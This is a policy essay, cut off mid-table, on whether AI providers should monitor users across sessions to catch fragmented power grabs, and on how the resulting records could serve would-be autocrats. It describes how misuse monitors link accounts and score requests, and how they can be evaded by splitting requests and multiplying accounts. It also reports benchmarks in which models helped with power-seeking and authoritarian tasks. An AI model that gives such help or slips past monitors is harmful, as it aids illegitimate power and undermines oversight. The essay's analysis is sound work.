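# How monitoring AI users to stop power grabs can itself concentrate power

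## Why monitoring across sessions is proposed, and why it is risky

A company that runs an AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude, and receives its users' requests, is that system's *provider*. By November 2026 more than a billion people were using AI chatbots every week, according to IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026), a conference listing from an association of privacy professionals. Providers train their systems to refuse harmful requests, and they also run automated monitors that look for misuse. A standard monitor scores one *session* at a time, meaning one conversation or agent task from its first request to its last. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task of many steps on its own.)

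*Cross-session monitoring* examines requests from several sessions or accounts together, to find patterns that no single session shows. One reason to want it is that someone planning to seize power could get an AI system's help in small pieces, none of which looks alarming.

To find such a pattern, a provider has to keep *records*. These include the text of conversations, account details and *derived records*, which a computer works out from a conversation and stores, such as a summary, a risk score or a link between two accounts. When the monitor finds something, it raises a *flag*, which marks an account or group of accounts for review. But the records also describe the political work of people who have done nothing wrong. A government can demand them, and the provider can exploit them. Fear of the records can also lead people to give up lawful opposition, which is called a *chilling effect*.

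### What counts as a power grab

A *power grab* is an attempt to gain or keep political power by illegitimate means, such as a coup or blocking a lawful transfer of power. The main difficulty is judging which means are illegitimate. Lobbying a legislature, winning by a landslide and suing over a close count are all legitimate ways to gain power.

Military or other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, by force or the threat of it, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. Coups have since become less common, and concern has shifted towards backsliding, in which a head of state works within the political system to remove the checks on the office. The report gives Venezuela, Hungary and Poland as examples among relatively mature democracies. At the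 extreme, backsliding ends in an executive coup, where the leader dissolves or bypasses the other branches of government. Much of the work of backsliding is legal research, drafting, staffing and persuasion, so it is the kind of power grab most likely to pass through a commercial AI system as a series of ordinary requests.

AI matters here because seizing power has always required many people, who can refuse to take part. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from a careers organisation, describes how AI workforces could let a small group seize a government without other people's help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup. AI systems have advanced a great deal since then, and they are already good at the simpler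 tasks a coup involves, such as summarising laws or drafting messages.

### Why a single session may not reveal it

AI models often agree to help a user take power from others, even when the user is open about this aim. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 192 requests in which the user wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. On average, the models refused 23.6 per cent of all requests and 41.3 per cent of those in which a whole society stood to lose power. The test also covers rivalries at work, in markets and in universities, so these figures do not measure help with coups specifically. The models also ran with their reasoning switched off. Still, every request ended by explicitly asking for help with shifting power, and most received at least some help.

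AI models refuse authoritarian requests less often when the requests are disguised as routine work. In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian playbooks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. When Hall instead asked for routine edits to software whose code plainly served an authoritarian project, all five models complied almost every time. Newer versions have since replaced these models.

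Better training might close that gap, since the purpose was visible in the code. Hall also describes a problem that is harder to fix with training. An official who asks for help to "streamline content moderation workflows" may be doing ordinary administration or building a tool of repression, and the model can't see the context that would show which.

In a *fragmented power grab*, someone exploits this by getting AI help through separate requests that each look innocent, so their purpose need not appear in any session.

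In section 5.2 of their report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects supplement refusals and real-time monitoring by systematically logging activity and later reviewing the patterns in it, together with context about the users' roles and duties. They argue that some misuse that would assist a coup is continuous with legal activity, such as lobbying. Defensive and offensive work can also look alike, since a person searching for a flaw in a computer system may mean to patch it or to exploit it. A model may therefore fail to recognise misuse within one session, and some patterns may appear only over many.

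The same limit applies outside politics. According to *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a single request rarely contains all the harm in a misuse incident, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence across millions of users.

Forethought qualifies its recommendation by saying that review after the fact helps much only if the person seeking power needs many bad responses from the model. Where one response could be enough to cause a catastrophe, as with AI systems in the military, the review comes too late. An attempt to block a transfer of power by legal and political means would probably need many such responses, because it takes weeks of research, drafting and organising.

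The phrase about roles and duties is harder to apply to ordinary accounts. Inside an AI company or a ministry, the employer knows what each person's job is and can ask why someone's requests fall so far outside it. The report is mainly concerned with people in such places, namely leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A member of the public has no duties that the provider knows of. The provider would have to ask users about their political role or infer it from what they type, and either method would add to the records it keeps on them.

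### Two planners with the same requests

Suppose a president looks likely to lose the coming election. An aide is preparing to block the transfer of power. A coalition of opposition parties suspects this and is preparing for a disputed result. Both ask the same commercial AI system for the same things, over several weeks and from several accounts.

| Request | Why the aide wants it | Why the coalition wants it |
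|---|---|---|
| A summary of the government's emergency powers | To find a pretext for delaying the handover | To know which orders it could challenge in court |
| A list of election officials | To decide whom to pressure | To know whom to call if a count stalls |
| Drafts of messages to the public | To make people distrust the result | To explain the count and ask for patience |
| A roster of volunteers | To organise resistance to the result | To staff polling places with observers |

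None of these requests should trouble a careful reviewer on its own. A civics teacher might ask for the summary of emergency powers, and every campaign keeps a roster. Together, the requests show a group organising itself around the machinery of an election, and cross-session monitoring can detect that pattern. But the aide and the coalition both fit it, so a monitor that flags the aide on this evidence must also flag the coalition, along with some election lawyers, journalists and students. Because people planning a power grab are rare, most of those flagged could easily be innocent.

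So linking the sessions deals with the fragmentation but doesn't make the purpose any clearer. A longer record might help, because the aide might eventually ask for something that makes sense only if the president means to stay in office after losing, and somebody who works with an AI system for weeks may not stay careful throughout. This is the best argument for logging, and a serious one. Knowing the aide's job might help too, although officials have honest reasons to read up on emergency powers, and an aide with something to hide can open a personal account. Both remedies require the provider to collect more about every planner, because it can't know in advance which planner is which.

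### How the records could serve the wrong side

A provider that keeps enough records to expose the aide also keeps the coalition's volunteer names, unsent messages, legal strategy and the links that show which accounts work together. Those records might be more useful to the aide than any draft the AI system could write.

The aide's side may also have an advantage in obtaining the monitor's records, because it may control the prosecutors and security services that can make legal demands on a provider. The coalition controls no such bodies. The aide may also leave fewer records. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require *zero data retention*, which means the provider does not store the customer's requests or the answers. The monitor would not see an aide working under such a contract, but it would see everything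 the coalition did on ordinary accounts.

The same article recommends comprehensive logging of government AI use, with automated flags to oversight bodies. It also recommends privacy technology that protects organisers from state surveillance, and concedes that such tools "can also shield collusion". These recommendations are in tension, but both can be followed if the logging covers only the state and the privacy technology protects citizens. That seems right as a starting point, but the distinction is hard to apply when an aide uses a personal account or a coalition of organisers includes a sitting governor.

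*Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a blog post, more hopefully suggests that AI can scale oversight just as it can scale surveillance. But with cross-session monitoring, the two may be the same software running on the same records, and whether it amounts to oversight or surveillance depends on who controls it.

A general worry about safeguards against power grabs is that they will fail when they are most needed. 80,000 Hours warns that people in authority might remove inconvenient safeguards, and that badly executed plans could backfire. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar respond to the first point that a leader could not remove some of these safeguards alone, and that many would-be usurpers are opportunists whom even a removable safeguard might deter. That is a fair answer for a rule that tells models to refuse, but it works less well for a store of records, because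 a leader would gain more by taking over the store than by removing it. Davidson et al. mention in a footnote that courts could subpoena logs, but they treat this as a legal risk to the company, when the coalition has much more to lose.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) describes four ways a stored conversation can leave the user's control. All four would be possible in the example.

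- The provider refers it to the police. Companies decide, largely in private, which alarming conversations to pass on. Christakis examines two cases involving shootings, in Tumbler Ridge and at Florida State University, and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg. The public can see almost nothing of the criteria, the volumes or the error rates. A flag for a suspected power grab would give providers a new reason to make such referrals, possibly to a police force that answers to the president.
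- The state demands it, by subpoena, court order or warrant. This is *compelled disclosure*. A preservation request can keep a conversation in existence after the user has pressed "delete". A newer kind of demand, the *reverse search*, names no suspect and asks for everyone who typed a certain prompt. In the example, that could mean everyone who asked about emergency powers.
- An opponent in a lawsuit obtains it. In a copyright suit against OpenAI, a Manhattan federal court told the company in December 2025 to give the other side's lawyers twenty million of its users' chats, and within three months the demand had grown past a hundred million. The great majority came from people with no part in the dispute. Contested elections produce lawsuits as well, and the two planners would be on opposite sides.
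- A breach exposes it. Chatbot conversations have already leaked through open databases, sharing features and exposed credentials.

A provider that stores conversations for ordinary commercial reasons already runs all of these risks. Christakis finds that the choices that make a chatbot useful, such as retention, memory and logging, also make its records searchable and open to disclosure. Cross-session monitoring adds to the risks mainly by creating records derived from the conversations, such as links between accounts. Someone who obtains those links may learn who belongs to the coalition, while a single conversation shows only what one person asked.

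A provider could narrow all four routes by making itself unable to read conversations. On 13 May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that does this for chats with its AI assistant. It uses *confidential processing*, which runs the system inside protected hardware that the provider cannot see into. But as Christakis points out, a provider that cannot see a conversation also cannot step in to prevent harm. In the example, confidential processing would hide both the aide's plans and the coalition's from the provider.

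## What the monitor must record, and how often it would be wrong

A provider that can read its users' conversations still needs a system for connecting those conversations. The system has to tie requests to a person or group, keep a history, find related requests, assess them together and send suspicious sets of requests to a human reviewer. Each step creates a new record.

Two designs from 2026 show how this could work, though both look for crime, not political plots. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, describe a monitor that follows one user through many sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes one that looks for related requests from different accounts. A monitor for fragmented power grabs would probably have to do both, since a plot might run through one official's account or twenty people's.

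### The records each step creates

The monitor starts by deciding which requests belong together. Isak and Dressman group them by user account. They point out that an attacker can get around this by opening more accounts, and suggest using identifiers that are harder to multiply, such as payment details, login tokens, IP addresses and device fingerprints.

Providers already link accounts in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company, which makes Claude, traced about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three rival AI laboratories that were training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's evidence included IP addresses and, for one laboratory, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic also identified specific researchers at that laboratory from the technical data attached to its requests.

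The new record is a link between accounts, and these links can expose an organiser without any conversation text. If one account is linked to forty others, and all of them were busy in the weeks before an election, its owner is probably organising something.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring of this kind needs something beyond the requests, such as a reliable way to link the identities behind them, a cost for creating new identities, or control over how the answers are used. A provider that relies on linking identities has a reason to check identity documents and block anonymous use. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so an organisation with money can buy accounts that are hard to connect. A local activist who uses a pseudonym to avoid being known as a member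 of the opposition has fewer options, so these measures would hurt them more.

Leaving out the name may not protect the activist. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, removed direct identifiers from descriptions of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and had an AI agent search the web for the people behind the accounts. The agent correctly identified 67 per cent of them, and nine in ten of its guesses were right. Each search cost between one and four dollars. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than most. But the agent also identified an estimated nine of 125 scientists from redacted transcripts of interviews conducted by an AI, which are closer to chat logs. Anyone who obtains stored conversations could try the same thing, even if the provider never had.

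The next step is to keep a history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives an example of misuse that only a history would reveal. People seeking remote jobs under fake identities asked an AI system for cover letters and answers to interview questions.

Magnet stores a compact history of each user. Experts first list the components that an attack requires, such as a login form that captures passwords or code that sends email. After each session, a language model reads the AI's answers and marks which components they supplied. The monitor adds these to the user's inventory, and flags the user once the inventory includes a chosen fraction of the components for any one attack. The monitor never removes anything from the inventory, so an attacker can't hide the evidence by adding harmless sessions.

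A political version would need its own list of components, and the obvious entries are what both planners in the earlier example asked for. Few honest users assemble a phishing kit by accident, but an election lawyer who used the system for three years might collect nearly every item on a political list just by doing the job. The inventory would also be a short, readable summary of the lawyer's work.

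To find related requests from different people, the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring* gives each request a suspicion score, then converts the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The request joins the nearest cluster of earlier requests, or starts a new one if none is close. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious requests. This groups people by what they ask about, so two strangers who ask about the same recount deadline may end up in one cluster.

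Reviewers also need to know what each cluster is about. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from AI-written summaries, reproduces a prompt for naming each cluster with a language model in at most ten words. The prompt includes an instruction to describe sensitive topics specifically, because "specificity is necessary for monitoring". A political label that follows this instruction might be "Plan legal challenges to the northern district count". Anyone with that label and the list of accounts under it would know who was preparing the challenges without reading anything they had written.

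A second language model then judges the related requests together. In *Stateful Online Monitoring* this happens only when a new request is highly suspicious, or when several moderately suspicious ones have accumulated in a cluster. Magnet's verdicts take the form "this entity has accrued k of n components of attack T". In a political case, the verdict might be that an account has accrued five of the seven components needed to block a transfer of power. A later reader might not realise that a lawful recount campaign needs the same five.

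Finally, a human reviewer opens the case and reads what everyone in the group wrote. The reviewer's notes and decision become a record too. If the decision is wrong, this may be the most damaging record, because an employee has written that certain people might be planning a coup. Even if the reviewer clears the group, the file still shows that the provider once suspected them.

### What happens when almost everyone is innocent

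How many of the reviewer's cases involve innocent people depends heavily on how rare the guilty are. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose 10 million accounts use an AI system for political work, and 100 of them belong to a real attempt to seize power. The monitor flags 90 per cent of those 100 accounts. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent accounts, which is its *false-positive rate*.

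- Guilty accounts flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- Innocent accounts flagged: 0.1% of 9,999,900 = about 10,000
- Share of flags that are right: 90 ÷ 10,090 = 0.9%, or about 1 in 112

Catching more of the guilty barely helps. Even if the monitor found all 100, only about one in 101 flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, a monitor that caught 90 of the 100 could flag only 90 innocent accounts. That would require a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than 0.1 per cent.

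A second check could close the gap, but it would have to clear more than 99 per cent of the innocent accounts while still flagging all 90 guilty ones. At an hour per case, one person would need five or six years to do this, and would spend nearly all of that time reading the political work of innocent people.

The example also assumes that the monitor runs only once. If it ran every month and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 120,000 innocent accounts in a year. More likely, it would flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would lower the total but be worse for those people.

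Someone could still want the monitor despite these odds, because a coup can harm millions of people and a mistaken flag does little harm to each innocent person if only the reviewer sees it. So the case for accepting 10,000 mistaken flags depends on the provider being able to keep them from anyone who would use them for a purpose other than review.

### Error rates for other kinds of misuse

The assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is within the range that providers have reached for other misuse, but only on easier tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic tested on dangerous chemistry questions, one conversation at a time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes that system's successor, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

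Other researchers have worked on longer tasks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) presents a small classifier that checks an AI model's internal activity for signs of hacking. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tests 17 monitor configurations, partly on harmful tasks that a user had split into innocent-looking requests within one session.

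| Source | What the monitor looks for | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Dangerous chemistry, in one conversation | No comparable figure | 0.38% of conversations |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Weapons, in one conversation | No comparable figure | 0.05% of traffic |
| Alfano and colleagues | Hacking, in one session | 93.1% of harmful passages | 5.44% of harmless test sessions; 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions |
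| Pramod and colleagues | Split-up tasks, in one session | 78–96% for most configurations | Up to 10%, a limit set in advance |
| *Stateful Online Monitoring* | Hacking split across accounts | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.47% of conversations |
| Isak and Dressman | Phishing and firebombs, across sessions | 75% | About 3.6%, if half the test cases were attacks |

The weapons classifiers' rate of extra refusals or flags in real traffic fell from 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent in a year, though some of those refusals or flags may have been correct. But these classifiers have a narrow task, limited to a single conversation. The two monitors that work across sessions have much higher rates. At 1.47 per cent, the monitor in the example would flag about 147,000 innocent accounts.

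That comparison is rough, because most of these studies count conversations while the example counts accounts. If a user has 100 conversations, each with an independent 0.05 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is nearly 5 per cent. Real errors probably aren't independent, and a cross-session monitor doesn't have to flag an account over one odd conversation. The rate per account could therefore be higher or lower than the published rate per conversation.

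The tests also contain a much higher share of guilty cases than real life would. *Stateful Online Monitoring* used at most 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, while the example has 100,000 innocent accounts for every guilty one. To catch about 85 per cent of the campaigns, the monitor had to flag roughly 3 per cent of harmless conversations when they outnumbered harmful ones by ten to one. That share rose to 4.3 per cent at a hundred to one.

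A monitor's good test score can be misleading. Isak and Dressman's results imply that about 95 per cent of Magnet's flags were right. If half of their test cases were attacks, the monitor also flagged about 3.6 per cent of the harmless ones. With those error rates, it would flag 75 guilty accounts in the example and about 360,000 innocent ones.

An average rate also doesn't show who gets flagged. At the same setting, Alfano and colleagues' classifier flagged harmless sessions from their cyber-misuse test set about ten times as often as ordinary coding sessions. Similarly, a political monitor would probably make most of its mistakes on election lawyers, opposition organisers and journalists who cover coups, while most of the 10 million accounts in the example might never be wrongly flagged.

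Even proving that a monitor is accurate enough would be difficult. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but this shows only that its true rate of false alarms is probably below 0.12 per cent. To show in the same way that a political monitor's rate was below 9 in a million, a provider would need to test it on about 430,000 innocent accounts without a single flag.

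### Why politics is harder to label than malware

A tester can type a password into a fake login page to check whether the page captures it. Isak and Dressman scored their phishing attacks on eight such points, including whether the page stored the password and whether the email linked to the page. There is no similar test for whether a volunteer roster is part of a coup.

Some security cases are also ambiguous. Scanning a network is harmless if its owner asked for it but may be a crime otherwise. Alfano and colleagues' labelling system left a passage unlabelled when the system's answers to a series of policy questions led to different conclusions. Pramod and colleagues had AI raters mark where in a session the harm began, and two raters chose the same message in only 67.5 per cent of the 40 sessions both had labelled.

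In security, though, a fact such as whether the owner gave permission would usually settle the matter. In politics, the deciding fact may not exist yet. Whether a group is defending an election result or trying to overturn it can depend on a court ruling that is months away, and people may still disagree after the ruling. If the group's opponents take power, they may decide how to label what the group did.

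This undermines a central idea in Magnet. Isak and Dressman advise providers to track what a user has obtained and to treat stated intent as a separate signal, because an attacker can easily lie about it. That makes sense for a phishing kit, which is dangerous whoever holds it. But the two planners in the earlier example would obtain the same things, so a political monitor could tell them apart only by their intent, which is the easiest evidence to fake.

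The monitor would also need labelled training data. Alfano and colleagues trained their classifier on more than a million labelled passages, many of them from simulated attacks, and its performance was still improving as they added more. A provider could simulate power grabs too, but its staff would have to decide which simulated opposition groups were legitimate, and the monitor would then apply their definition of acceptable politics.

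A provider could avoid much of this by labelling only the clearest cases, such as a request to draft orders for soldiers to occupy a parliament. The error rate might then be close to that of the weapons classifiers. But a monitor that reads one session at a time could usually catch such a request, so labelling only these cases would do little about fragmented power grabs.

### The reply that providers already keep logs

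A supporter of political monitoring could reply that providers already store conversations and search them for fraud, hacking and weapons, so one more search adds little. Much of this is true. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It linked the 24,000 fraudulent accounts without a political monitor. Anyone who obtained stored conversations could also have a language model sort them by political subject.

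Unlike an abuse monitor, a political monitor has to record that someone is drafting a challenge to an election count, even if that person is innocent. Once these labels exist, a single query can list everyone working on the challenge. Without them, a searcher has to obtain and process all the conversations, which takes more effort and becomes impossible after the provider deletes the text. If political scores followed Anthropic's current retention limits, a score could outlast the conversation behind it by five years, and nobody could then check whether it was fair.

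The links between a political coalition's accounts would also be more sensitive. When Anthropic connected the 24,000 accounts, it exposed three companies hiding behind them. A coalition's accounts belong to separate people who have chosen to work together, so connecting the accounts exposes those people and their relationships.

Political monitoring also requires keeping records for longer. Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, saying that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests. Thirty days may be enough to spot someone trying many versions of a forbidden prompt, but an attempt to stay in office after losing an election could begin before the campaign and continue until the handover.

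Some providers are moving towards storing less data. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a way to find misuse across related interactions without retaining business customers' data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped its 30-day requirement less than three months after introducing it, following objections from business customers. A provider that wanted a year of political history would need to keep data about twelve times as long as the period those customers objected to.

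## Deciding whose use to monitor

Keeping a year of political history is a lot to impose on every user, but a provider could monitor fewer people. It could limit cross-session monitoring to people whose roles would help them seize power, such as officials, soldiers and the staff of AI companies. Or it could wait until someone's conduct raises a flag, and link that person's sessions from then on.

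| Whom the monitor covers | Power grabs it could reveal | Power grabs it would miss | Whose lawful politics it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | Any that runs through accounts the provider can read, including one led by people without office | Any that runs through accounts whose text the provider doesn't store | Everyone's |
| People in certain roles | A president staying on after losing, a military coup, a takeover from inside an AI company | One led by a party out of power, a militia or a rich backer | That of officials, including opposition legislators and staff preparing to report wrongdoing |
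| People already flagged | One whose planners slip early | One in which every request looks innocent | That of people whose honest work resembles plotting, such as election lawyers |

Choosing by role greatly improves the odds that a flag is right. In the earlier example, 100 of 10 million accounts belonged to real plotters, and fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct. Suppose 200,000 of those accounts belong to people in the chosen roles, and half of the plotters are among them. With the same error rates:

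- Guilty accounts flagged: 90% of 50 = 45
- Innocent accounts flagged: 0.1% of 199,950 = about 200
- Share of flags that are right: 45 ÷ 245 = 18%

Officials read about emergency powers as part of their job, though, so the monitor would probably make more mistakes with them. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, only about 2 per cent of its flags would be correct.

Monitoring only people who have been flagged puts the fewest people under close attention, but a fragmented power grab may never trigger the first flag. It also protects less privacy than it seems to, because the provider can examine a newly flagged person's past six months only if it has already kept six months of everybody's conversations. If the provider accepted police tips as flags, the aide's side could put the coalition under monitoring just by reporting it.

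### What the provider must know about identity

Role-based monitoring requires the provider to know who holds which role. This is fairly easy at work. When a ministry opens accounts for its staff, the provider can monitor the whole workplace without learning anyone's name, and the ministry can match an account to a job if a reviewer needs to know.

Personal accounts are much harder. To find the soldiers among 10 million consumers, a provider would have to check everyone's identity against a list of soldiers, and so identify all the people it had decided not to monitor. If the provider asked users about their jobs instead, plotters could lie. If it guessed from their conversations, it would be storing labels such as "probably an army officer", which a foreign intelligence service would like to have.

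The provider would also need to know when people leave their posts, and to decide what to do about contractors, campaign staff and a president's unpaid advisers. "Official" is also too broad, since it includes opposition legislators. A better test might be whether the role gives someone command of armed forces or police, control over a vote count or a handover, or access to an AI company's most capable models. Most people who meet that test have workplace accounts, so a provider could monitor those and leave personal accounts alone. However, providers often store the least data for workplace accounts.

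### The coverage gap

Government contracts that require zero data retention could prevent AI providers from monitoring many officials' use. Providers may therefore monitor citizens but miss the people best placed to seize power. Forethought cites these contracts as an example of why companies are badly placed to police governments.

Providers' published terms show how uneven the coverage is. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes Claude's consumer plans from zero data retention but lets organisations that connect their own software to Claude ask for it. Even then, Anthropic may keep a session if the law requires it or an automated system flags it.

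Anthropic still keeps 30 days of data by default for its strongest models. But Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible organisations can now use some of these models with zero retention for their internal business applications. This exemption is temporary and is meant to lead to a system in which customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

OpenAI's planned system for spotting misuse without retaining customers' data is similar. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. The customer investigates the alert in its own records and chooses whether to share them. That makes sense for a bank with one dishonest employee, but if the customer is the president's office and an aide is suspected of misuse, the aide's own colleagues would investigate.

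US agencies can also buy OpenAI's models through Microsoft's separate government cloud. Microsoft leaves some of its abuse monitoring switched off there and makes the agency responsible for detecting misuse. In July 2025, no feature of that service stored customers' data. The limits on monitoring were still in Microsoft's documentation in April 2026.

Providers may know least about classified work. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it cannot see into its models or shut them down once the Pentagon deploys them. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) had described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems.

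A provider can negotiate to monitor classified government use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the company runs its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI uses these to enforce three red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. None specifically covers helping a leader stay in office after losing an election, but OpenAI could presumably add a classifier for that.

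Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention agreements. A provider could add up results like these over many months without storing any text. The reviewer would then see only a score, and could hardly tell the aide from an honest official. When people run models on their own machines, the provider doesn't have a score either.

The other gap is inside the AI companies. Their leaders can use models that the public can't, and may also control the monitor. An executive could exempt a few accounts or have an engineer raise the threshold for a flag. In a 2025 report, Forethought recommends security that holds even against senior executives, and a company's internal monitoring would have to meet the same standard.

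### Logging the powerful

These gaps strengthen the case for logging the AI use of people who could seize power instead of monitoring citizens' accounts. Under Forethought's proposal for the US government, the logs would count as federal records. Automatic flags about suspicious AI behaviour might go to a congressional committee, or to a court like the one that reviews secret surveillance requests under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security.

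In the earlier example, the aide's office would log the request about emergency powers alongside the aide's job title. A committee could then ask why someone in that job needed a list of election officials. Officials at work also have a weaker claim to privacy than citizens organising a campaign, because they act on the public's behalf and use its authority.

Some of the software needed for monitoring already exists. For business customers, Anthropic by default stores transcripts of certain sessions on employees' machines for six years, including sessions in its coding tool, Claude Code. A government that wanted such logs could make them a condition of purchase.

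An AI company could log its internal use in the same way, including what its executives ask of unreleased models, and report flagged use to someone outside the company. Forethought's 2025 report also recommends that companies share information about how they use their computing power. That could be a useful second check, because an executive who secretly trained a model to be loyal to one person might delete the prompts but would still have to account for the computing time.

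### What public-records law covers

US federal law does not yet require anything like this. The National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, told agencies in August 2026 that using an AI platform does not in itself create federal records. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), a prompt is likely to become a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official business. Text that stays only on ChatGPT or Claude may not qualify.

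Even a complete log of employees' AI use isn't automatically a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. Some products also let individual employees switch logging off. If a record serves only to produce a later one, the agency may also delete it as soon as the later one exists.

In an example from the National Archives, an employee asks an AI system preliminary questions but doesn't use or share the answers. Her questions are probably not records. An aide who read a summary of emergency powers and told nobody might leave no record either, although such early research could be the best evidence of a plan. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies shield their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI use. Congress would probably have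 to change the law to make every log a federal record.

Some state and local governments have disclosed more. In the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026), the media lawyer Steve Zansberg says reporters used Washington State's records law to obtain ChatGPT conversations from two cities, which revealed alleged bid-rigging. The Texas transportation department also released its employees' conversations. North Carolina's retention rules cover prompts, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* describes a similar release in Britain.

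Other bodies, including the federal housing department and the city of Colorado Springs, have refused. Both relied on an exemption that protects officials' deliberations before a decision. By September 2026, no court had published a ruling on how records laws apply to officials' conversations with AI. Zansberg thinks existing legal principles strongly favour disclosure, but in a summary that Reason published, he expects disputes over poor record retention, high costs and claims of privilege.

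Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) examined the ChatGPT history of the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. According to *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026), the magazine obtained the history, which covered 1,974 sessions over nearly three years, through a records request. While drafting replies to residents angry about a zoning decision, the manager asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". Although this local dispute was far less serious than a coup, it supports the argument that someone who works with an AI system for years will eventually type something revealing.

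### Secrets, private accounts and plotters without office

The hardest objection to answer about logging officials' AI use is that much of the work that matters most is classified. Forethought concedes that outside scrutiny of classified work may be especially difficult. A court or committee whose members have security clearance could receive the flags without making anything public, but legislatures often lack the access and technical capacity to use them.

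A log of everything a government asks its AI systems would also be very valuable to foreign spies. To reduce that risk, an agency could keep the full log on its own secure systems and send out only the flags. In March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, proposed contract rules that would give the government ownership of its prompts, the answers and the logs, as Jenner & Block describe. Government ownership may protect secrets from the provider, but it could also leave the president's appointees in charge of any evidence against the president.

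Officials may move to accounts that nobody logs. American Oversight, a watchdog group, has sued top US officials for discussing national security on the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete themselves. Switching to an unlogged AI account is just as easy. The Kingsland manager used a free ChatGPT account, according to AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

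The law can partly address officials' use of private accounts. D.C. Office of Open Government (2026) cites rulings by the Washington and Vermont supreme courts that apply records laws to public business on personal phones and in private accounts. If a rule required officials to do all their AI-assisted work on logged systems, an investigator would only have to show that an official had broken it, which is much easier than proving a plot. But somebody first has to discover the private account, and a colleague is more likely to do that than a monitor. Forethought's proposal to let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress would help colleagues report what they find.

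Logging powerful people's AI use doesn't cover plotters who hold no office. Many of them would need help from soldiers or officials, whose use the logs would cover, but a militia or a rich backer could still prepare for months on ordinary accounts. A provider could catch their most blatant requests by checking each session separately, and the police could investigate named suspects. In the example, extending cross-session monitoring to the other 9.8 million accounts would find 45 more plotters but wrongly flag about 9,800 people.

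## What governments can obtain

A government that wanted the names of those 9,800 people could demand them from the provider. In the United States, whether it succeeded would depend on which records it wanted, what kind of legal demand it used and how hard the provider resisted.

### Subpoenas, court orders and warrants

The main statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits what companies may disclose about the communications they carry or store for others. It also sets the kind of demand a government needs for each type of record. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), lawmakers feared that the Constitution might not protect data once a third party controlled it.

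| Legal demand | Who approves it | What it typically reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often only a prosecutor or an agency official | Who holds the account: name, email address, payment details |
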